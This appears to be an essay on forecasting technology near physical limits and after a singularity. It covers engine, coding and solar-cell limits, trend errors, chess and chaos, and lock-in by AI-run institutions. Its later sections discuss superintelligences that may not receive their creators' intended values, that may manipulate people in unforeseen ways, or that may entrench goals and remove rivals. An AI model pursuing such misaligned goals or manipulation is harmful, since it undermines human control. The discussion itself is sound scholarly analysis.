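Suppose a capability is six orders of magnitude below its ceiling and has been rising by 0.2 orders a year. The forecaster is unsure of the long-run rate and treats it as a bell curve centred on 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1. To reach the ceiling within *t* years, the capability must rise by at least 6/*t* orders a year. Reaching it within 30 years requires a rate of at least 0.2, which has a 50% chance. Reaching it within 100 years requires only 0.06, which is 1.4 standard errors below the centre, so the chance is 92%.

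The table shows the middle 80% of the forecast, in orders of magnitude above today's level.

| Years ahead | Chance of being at the ceiling | Middle 80% of the forecast | Width of that range | Width without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.7 to 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 16% | 1.4 to 6 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 50% | 2.2 to 6 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 79% | 3.6 to 6 | 2.4 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 92% | exactly 6 | 0 | 25.6 |

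Uncertainty grows for about 18 years and then shrinks, whereas without a ceiling it would keep growing. The chance of being at the ceiling never reaches 100%, because about 2% of the bell curve lies below zero, where there is no progress. Real technology would slow down as it neared the ceiling instead of stopping abruptly, so these dates are too early.

The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows where the ceiling is. If the estimate of the ceiling has a standard error of two orders of magnitude, that error remains however long the forecaster waits. The 80% range settles at about 3.4 to 8.6 orders of magnitude, a width of 5.1. This is a fifth of the width that the trend alone gives for 100 years ahead, but twice the width of the forecast for ten years ahead.

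A singularity would make the plateau come sooner. If it made progress ten times faster, the 50% point would come after 3 years and the 92% point after 10. For a date 20 years ahead, the chance of being at the ceiling would be 16% with no singularity and 96% if one begins today. A forecaster who considers the two cases equally likely gets 56%, and most of the remaining doubt is about whether there will be a singularity.

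### Heat engines, codes and solar cells

Some technologies have already come close to a limit calculated in advance. Three of them provide a rough test of the argument, though they don't show how often technologies get that close.

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot found that temperature limits the efficiency of every heat engine. In modern terms, an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*c/*T*h of the heat into work, where *T*h is the temperature of the heat source and *T*c that of the surroundings, in kelvin. James Watt's steam engines converted a few per cent. By the 1960s good power stations used steam at about 565 °C, for which Carnot's limit is 64%, and converted 35 to 40%. Their efficiency then hardly rose for decades because hotter steam needed expensive alloys, so a forecaster who expected it to approach 64% would have been wrong.

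A formula for the effective limit would have given a better forecast. In 1975 the physicists Frank Curzon and Boye Ahlborn calculated that an engine built to produce as much power as possible has an efficiency of 1 − √(*T*c/*T*h), which is 40% for those power stations. Heat must flow into such an engine quickly, which requires a temperature gap, and the gap wastes some of the heat's potential to do work. One British plant they examined achieved 36%. A Canadian nuclear plant reached 30%, slightly above its calculated 28%, so the formula is a good guide but not an upper bound.

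Engineers later raised the limit by building engines that run hotter. Gas turbines burn fuel at over 1,600 °C and pass their waste heat to a steam turbine, and the best combined plants now convert about 64% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Carnot's formula still holds, but the limit at this temperature is 84%. The formula sets the maximum efficiency for a given temperature, but forecasters could not use it to predict how hot future engines would run.

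Error-correcting codes are the most successful of the three cases. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that the maximum rate at which a channel with bandwidth *B*, signal power *S* and noise power *N* can carry data with arbitrarily few errors is *B* log₂(1 + *S/N*) bits per second. He didn't show how to build codes that reach this limit. For decades, practical codes needed about twice the minimum power, and many engineers believed that no one would get closer. In 1993 French researchers introduced turbo codes, which needed only about 17% more than the minimum. By 2001 another kind of code had come within 1% of the minimum in simulations.

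New codes beat the supposed practical limit but stayed within Shannon's bound. Since 2001, it has been completely safe to forecast that no new code will save more than 1% of the power on that kind of channel. But nobody could have predicted from the bound that the breakthrough would come in 1993. The codes that came within 1% were of a type that Robert Gallager invented in the early 1960s and engineers neglected for thirty years because they took too much computation. Wireless networks have also become much faster since 2001, mostly by using more antennas and wider frequency bands, both of which change the channel that Shannon's formula describes.

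In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency of a solar cell made of one light-absorbing material. Light below a certain energy passes straight through the material, and light above it loses its excess energy as heat. In ordinary sunlight, the limit is about 33.7% for the best choice of material. The best single-material cell so far reached 29.1% in 2018. Many people took the limit to apply to all solar cells, but cells made of more than one material have passed it.

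A stack of different materials wastes less energy, because each layer can absorb the part of the spectrum that suits it. A three-layer cell reached 35.8% efficiency in 2009, and another reached 39.5% in 2022. Cheaper stacks of perovskite on silicon reached 34.85% in 2025. As of 2025, the highest certified efficiency of any cell was 47.6%. The German institute Fraunhofer ISE achieved it in 2022 with a four-layer cell under sunlight concentrated 665 times. None of these cells broke the Shockley–Queisser limit, because it doesn't apply to stacks. An unlimited number of layers could in theory convert about 68% of ordinary sunlight, so that figure would have been a better starting point for forecasting the limit of all solar cells.

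### Comparing a ceiling with a trend

Forecasters usually predict a technology's progress by extending its past trend. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) tests this method on the historical costs of 53 technologies. For each point in the past, it forecasts later costs using only the data available then, and compares the forecasts with the actual costs.

In the simplest version of their model, costs fall at a steady average rate with random variation of size *K* each year, and the forecaster estimates the rate from *m* years of data. The typical squared error after *τ* years is then *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*). With five years of data, the typical error is 5.5*K* after ten years and 10*K* after twenty. The *τ* term comes from random variation in future years, and the *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the trend. The ceiling table above includes only the error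 from misjudging the trend. Their fuller model predicted the size of the real errors reasonably well, so forecasters using it can estimate roughly how accurate their forecasts will be.

Silicon solar cells show how knowing a physical limit can improve a forecast. The efficiency of the best laboratory cell rose from about 20% in 1985 to 25% in 1999. Extending that trend in a straight line to 2025 gives 34%, which is impossible for silicon alone. Since the 1980s, researchers have put the maximum for an ordinary silicon cell between 29% and 30%. A forecaster in 1999 who knew this, and guessed that efficiency would cover half the remaining distance to the limit by 2025, would have predicted about 27%. The record in 2025 was 27.8%.

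For the price of solar panels, the past trend gives a much better forecast than the limit on efficiency. The price fell by about 95% over roughly the same period, and nobody could have predicted that from the limit, because doubling the efficiency of a panel that costs the same to make only halves the price per watt. Most of the data that Farmer and Lafond used are costs of this kind. Engineers can work out the least energy or material that a product needs, but its price also depends on wages, interest rates and how many people are making it, and physics sets no useful minimum for those.

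## What physical limits leave unpredictable

The price of a solar panel depends on people's decisions as well as on physics. After a singularity, the most important decisions might be made by machines far more intelligent than people. Vernor Vinge doubted that anyone today could understand such minds well enough to predict what they would do.

### Whether people can understand greater minds

Vinge liked to compare humans trying to understand superhuman minds with fish trying to understand humans. In a 2008 interview, which Orban reproduces in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing. In an earlier interview, Wired's *Singular Visionary*, he said that things beyond a singularity are "completely unknowable".

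These minds would be hard to understand because they would think differently from humans, not just faster. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He called a mind that merely thinks faster than humans "weakly superhuman" and expected a strongly superhuman mind to be profoundly different. If he was right, more study wouldn't help people much, because they would lack the ability to understand such a mind, not just information about it.

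Hanson replied in 1998 that goldfish are a misleading comparison. A goldfish can't understand people because it can't think abstractly about anything, whereas people have a general language in which they can describe minds very different from their own. Computer scientists make a similar distinction between a pocket calculator, which performs only the operations its makers built in, and a general-purpose computer, which can run any program given enough time and memory. In Hanson's view, humans are already general in this sense. He pointed out that people had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious study. Although each person can handle only so much complexity, groups already manage systems that no single member understands.

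This is a good argument that people could in principle follow an explanation of a greater mind, but they might not follow it in time. A forecast is useful only if it arrives before the event, and reading a trillion-page explanation at a page a minute would take almost two million years.

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer to Hanson, only an intuition. He had also come to take seriously the more moderate possibility that the top level of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a human's but draws on a vast amount of processing beneath it. Such a mind would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. People might understand its goals but be unable to guess what it would think of next.

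The programmer Hal Finney, who took part in the same debate, thought that even insects predict humans fairly well in the ways that matter to them. A butterfly that avoids every large animal has a crude but correct model of the people who might try to catch it. Similarly, people might correctly predict a few simple things about a superintelligence without understanding its thoughts. But insects can't predict pesticides, and people might likewise fail to foresee some of the ways a superintelligence could harm them.

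In *Singularity*, a message to the Extropians mailing list, Hanson (1998) accepted Vinge's milder wording, that the world after a singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable". He thought the real dispute was now about timing, because most thoughtful people would agree that they can hardly imagine what their descendants might become after another billion years of improving technology. Vinge's radical claim was that a comparable change could take only a few years.

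About a week later, Vinge (1998) summarized his position in *Singularity* and repeated this milder claim. But he still held the stronger intuition. Three days after that message, he wrote that the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, described what lies beyond a singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". In the 2008 interview, he said he was closer than most people to the view that nobody can see past it.

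"Less knowable" is a matter of degree, so it allows some good forecasts. Which ones are possible depends partly on whether they concern what a greater mind will do or what it will achieve.

### Predicting decisions and predicting results

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof by contradiction that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its goals.

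1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is just as intelligent.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof rules out only a forecaster who is always right. Yampolskiy acknowledges that forecasts can still be better than random. Somebody who predicted 99% of a superintelligence's decisions could be much less intelligent than it is, since the other 1% might include all its best ideas. Step 3 also fails if the forecaster has help. A person who can't play chess can predict a chess program's moves by running a copy of it, as long as the program makes no random choices.

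Chess also shows that a result can be much easier to predict than the decisions that lead to it. The best programs are roughly 800 rating points ahead of the best humans. The standard rating formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about 1%, counting a draw as half a win, so the program wins at least 98 games in 100. If a grandmaster could guess 60% of the program's moves, the chance of guessing 40 in a row would be 0.6⁴⁰, or about one in 750 million.

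The result is this easy to predict only when one side is far stronger. Yampolskiy's example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its developers didn't know which moves it would choose, but they knew it would try to win. In 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by only 3½ points to 2½, and nobody could have been sure beforehand that it would win.

Some forecasters can predict moves better than others. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) describes an experiment in which the chess program Stockfish chose moves in 100 mid-game positions, with a limit on how many possible positions it could examine. Once the limit was above about half a million, doubling it changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. A weaker version could therefore predict about 95% of the moves of a version that searched twice as much. But its chance of predicting 40 moves in a row would be only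 13% if the errors are independent. Yampolskiy's conclusion about precise and consistent prediction therefore holds here, although most individual forecasts would be right.

His proof doesn't affect forecasts, such as Nielsen's, that are based on what no designer can do. In chess, a king and a bishop can never checkmate a lone king, so anyone who knows the rules can predict that no player, however intelligent, will win with those pieces.

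A forecaster has to know the rules to say what they forbid, though. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI safety, which contrasts chemistry with human psychology. Chemists know the rules of chemical reactions well enough to be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Human psychology is much less well understood, and people keep finding surprising ways to influence one another, so a superintelligence might find many more. Arbital also notes that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, although both had the same kind of brain.

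### Why a known limit does not reveal the design

Hutter points out that chess has a perfect strategy that is easy to describe. The player examines every possible line to the end of the game, assumes the opponent will always choose the best reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. This is easy in tic-tac-toe but far beyond any existing computer in chess. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player but probably not a perfect Go player. In both games, intelligence has an upper limit that players can approach but may never reach.

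Computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces. Some of these positions take more than 500 moves to win, and grandmasters can't explain the purpose of most of those moves. They can look up the result in a database, but knowing the result doesn't help them find the moves.

Engineers face similar searches. Suppose a delivery driver has to visit 20 cities and return home by the shortest route. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and a twenty-first city multiplies the number by 20. If a computer tries every route, making it a million times faster lets it handle only four more cities in the same time. Cleverer methods have found the shortest routes through some lists of tens of thousands of cities. But nobody knows a method that is fast for every list, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

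A forecaster can often calculate a lower bound on the length of the shortest route that is within about 1% of the true length, without finding the route itself. Similarly, a technology's performance near a physical limit is easier to forecast than its design. To predict the design as well, the forecaster would have to find it, so a person who could work out today exactly which motor engineers will build in 2100 would have invented that motor today.

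Some systems are even harder to predict, because the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this *computational irreducibility*, and his examples are *cellular automata*, rows of black and white cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. In the automaton called rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Rule 110 can run any computer program if the first row encodes it. There is no general shortcut for predicting rule 110, because that would be a shortcut for predicting every program.

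Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can decide for every program whether it will behave in some particular way, such as ever printing a certain number. Programmers can still prove what many individual programs will do, especially if they wrote them with such proofs in mind.

### What coarse forecasts keep

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, found that irreducible systems can become predictable if the forecaster asks for less detail. They grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule that governed the blocks. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains that grouping the cells and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running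 the original automaton and then grouping the cells. For rule 110, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a much simpler, predictable rule that met this condition.

Another automaton, rule 146, shows how this can happen. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Most starting rows produce patterns that look random. But checking the possible cases shows that three cells in a row all become black only if they and the cells on both sides of them were black one step earlier.

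If we group the cells in threes and call a group solid when all its cells are black, a group is solid after three steps only if it and both neighbouring groups were solid at the start. Solid regions therefore shrink at a steady rate, and new ones never appear. This predicts every solid group exactly, but it is not very informative, because the solid groups soon vanish from most rows while the irregular pattern continues.

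Even a familiar system can be predictable as a whole when its parts are not. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules, each of which becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The share of molecules in the left half of the room still stays within about one part in three trillion of a half, because the random differences nearly cancel out.

After a singularity, the amount of energy a civilisation collects may be as easy to predict as the air pressure in a room, while its use of that energy may be as hard to predict as the path of one air molecule. Broad forecasts become unreliable when small differences grow instead of cancelling out. Unlike a molecule, which can't noticeably change the air pressure, a single inventor or political leader can change a whole society.

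### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* gives a simple example, an object whose position each second is the square of its previous position, minus 1.9. Someone who measures its starting position to within one angstrom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) can predict its position for about 49 seconds. A measurement a million times more accurate extends this to only 74 seconds. Each tenfold improvement adds about four seconds, because the error takes about that long to grow tenfold.

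Reducing the error to the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, would only about triple the original 49-second forecast. The paper treats this length as the smallest measurable distance, a common view among physicists but not an established fact. For three bodies attracting one another by gravity, the same improvement extends the forecast from about half an hour to almost three hours. The paper also cites research suggesting that nobody will ever forecast local weather more than 15 or 16 days ahead, however good their measurements.

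These limits apply to a superintelligence as much as to us, and they would remain on a technological plateau. Better measurements hardly improve forecasts of the range of outcomes either, but that range is often already easy to predict. In the simple example, the object always stays between −2 and 2. A forecaster who can't tell whether it will rain on a given day next year can still say how many rainy days there will probably be.

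The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than humans at predicting and planning. This doesn't follow, because planning often requires control more than prediction. A cyclist can't predict which way an unsteered bicycle will fall, but stays upright by correcting small errors before they grow. A machine that measured the chaotic object's position every second to within an angstrom could keep it on a planned path with nudges of a few angstroms, and could forecast its position for as long as the nudges continued.

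Even the modest gains predicted in the paper could be decisive. According to the same paper, a chess player who found a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games.

### Whether the founders' values settle the outcome

Nick Bostrom's forecast, described earlier, applies this idea of control to a whole civilisation. He predicted that the values of the first superintelligence's creators will decide how the world is eventually arranged. He called this the *track hypothesis* because the future would contain a number of tracks, one for each set of values that might prevail. He assumed that a superintelligence would have no reason to change its most fundamental values and would have the technology to make the world match them. Forecasting the end state would then require knowing only which values the most influential people were likely to hold when they built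 the first superintelligence.

Physical limits make the hypothesis more useful because they determine how much of anything the available matter and energy could provide. But as Bostrom cautioned, the best arrangement might still be hard to compute. For example, nobody knows the answer to his question about what the universe would have to look like to contain as much pleasure as possible.

A forecaster who knew the physical limits and a superintelligence's simple goal could still be wrong by a factor of a thousand because of one detail in how the goal is defined. One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligence whose only purpose is to make as many park benches as possible. If each bench has a mass of 60 kilograms, the Earth contains enough matter for about 10²³ of them. If a model bench a tenth as long, wide and high also counts, each one needs a thousandth as much matter, and the total rises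 to about 10²⁶.

The hypothesis also assumes that the creators succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom treated failure to do so as a serious mistake. If such mistakes are likely, a forecaster can't restrict the possible tracks to those based on values that influential people hold.

### The case for lasting lock-in

A course of development leads to a predictable end only if civilisation stays on it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. The institution would have to preserve the information that defines its goals, act on those goals and prevent disruption.

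Preserving information is the easiest part. Suppose an institution stores its goals in 21 copies, and each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of changing in a century. Every century, machines compare the copies and restore each bit to the majority version. A mistake survives only if at least 11 copies of the same bit change in the same century, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. For goals that take a billion bits to describe, the chance of any lasting mistake in a million years is about one in 3,000. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the method would not protect against a war that destroyed all of them.

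Carrying out the goals is harder, because the same words can come to mean something else. The text of the First Amendment to the US Constitution has not changed since 1791, but judges now read it very differently. An institution run by AI could reduce this problem by storing the original AI along with the law and starting up an identical copy to rule on each dispute.

To prevent disruption, the institution would have to avoid what brought down earlier ones. Finnveden and colleagues list several past sources of instability, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social changes that favour new values. AI systems need not age, a world government would have no foreign rivals on Earth, and a civilisation at technological maturity would have few inventions left to make.

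These are good reasons to think lock-in is possible, but it would require extreme reliability. An institution with a 0.1% chance of collapse per century would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million years. To have an even chance, it would need a risk below 0.007% per century. No human institution has shown such reliability. Assuming a constant risk may be too pessimistic, though, because the risk might fall as the institution removed its enemies and spread its copies over a wider area.

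Lock-in would also help forecasters much more if they lived after it and knew the institution's goals. They could then predict a great deal. Forecasters living before it would face one large uncertainty, about who would win and what they would want, instead of many small ones.

### The case from rivalry and conflict

Hutter expects competition to reshape whatever goals machines start with. In a virtual society with many members, those who want to acquire computing resources will get more of them and spread. Hanson similarly expected competition to favour space colonists who keep expanding.

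The process can begin with a small difference in growth rates. If 1% of resources belong to agents whose holdings grow by 3% a year, and everyone else's grow by 2%, the faster group will own half of everything after about 470 years. The founders' values would then be a poor guide to the outcome, but a forecaster could still predict that competitive agents would dominate.

This argument is strongest while unclaimed resources remain to compete for. Once agents have divided up everything within reach, one can grow only by taking from another, and the division might last if defence is easier than attack. Hutter also considers that cooperation might replace competition, perhaps under a powerful world government that severely limits individual freedom. The crucial question for both sides is therefore whether a singularity leaves one authority in control or many rivals.

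Distance makes central control harder. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so a capital could not respond quickly to a distant revolt. It could send out copies of the same AI with the same goals, but the copies would face different local conditions and learn different things. If one changed, the others might not find out until it had built a large army.

### Whether an end to invention would bring calm

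New technology has caused much of the upheaval in human history. Gunpowder helped kings defeat nobles in their castles, and factories drew millions of people from farms to cities. If technology stopped changing, forecasts of society would lose one large source of error, because no state could gain an advantage from a weapon its rivals had never seen, and no new industry could ruin an old elite.

Other sources of unpredictability would remain. Chinese dynasties rose and fell for two thousand years while technology changed much more slowly than today. Christianity and Islam transformed continents without depending on a major invention. The main rules of chess have hardly changed for five centuries, yet nobody in 1600 could have predicted today's favourite openings or who would be world champion.

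Hutter imagines a virtual world that runs on a fixed amount of computing power. Its inhabitants might know every law of their world, because they know the program that runs it. He still expects new fashions, interests, art and virtual inventions, and thinks the society could suddenly change character or collapse.

A plateau could add a cause of conflict. While an economy grows, everyone can become richer at once, but if growth almost stops, a group that wants much more can get it only by taking it from others. Hutter expects resources to become scarce in any world with many competing inhabitants, however plentiful they are at first. If invention ended, military technology would therefore be easier to forecast, but wars would not necessarily be less frequent.

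### Insiders and outsiders

Hutter gives an extreme example of Chislenko's point that a horizon depends on the observer. In his example, a fixed amount of matter turns into ever faster computers. Software minds (*insiders*) take part in this singularity, while ordinary humans (*outsiders*) watch it. The outsiders might at first record what happens inside and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they could measure only coarse statistics or physical properties such as heat. They might not recognise what they saw as a society, because efficiently compressed information looks like random noise.

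Life could seem quite normal to the insiders. If their minds and virtual surroundings speed up equally, they notice no change except that the world outside appears to slow down. They might have stable institutions, reliable statistics and good forecasts for the following year.

Suppose the insiders live a million times faster than the outsiders. A year for them lasts 32 seconds outside, and a day outside lasts about 2,700 years for them. An outsider predicting what the virtual society will be like tomorrow is looking as far ahead, in the insiders' time, as someone in the eighth century BC predicting today's world. The insiders may be able to predict their own next year much better without being any better at predicting their next 2,700 years.

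Hutter suggests that outsiders could replay their recordings slowly and understand what was going on if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not too far below it. He thinks it unlikely that humans are so close. Even if they are, recordings of a single day would take 2,700 years to watch at normal speed.

Outsiders could predict some things as well as anyone. If the virtual world's computer runs on a steady gigawatt of electricity, it will give off about a gigawatt of heat tomorrow, whatever happens during the 2,700 years that pass inside it by then.
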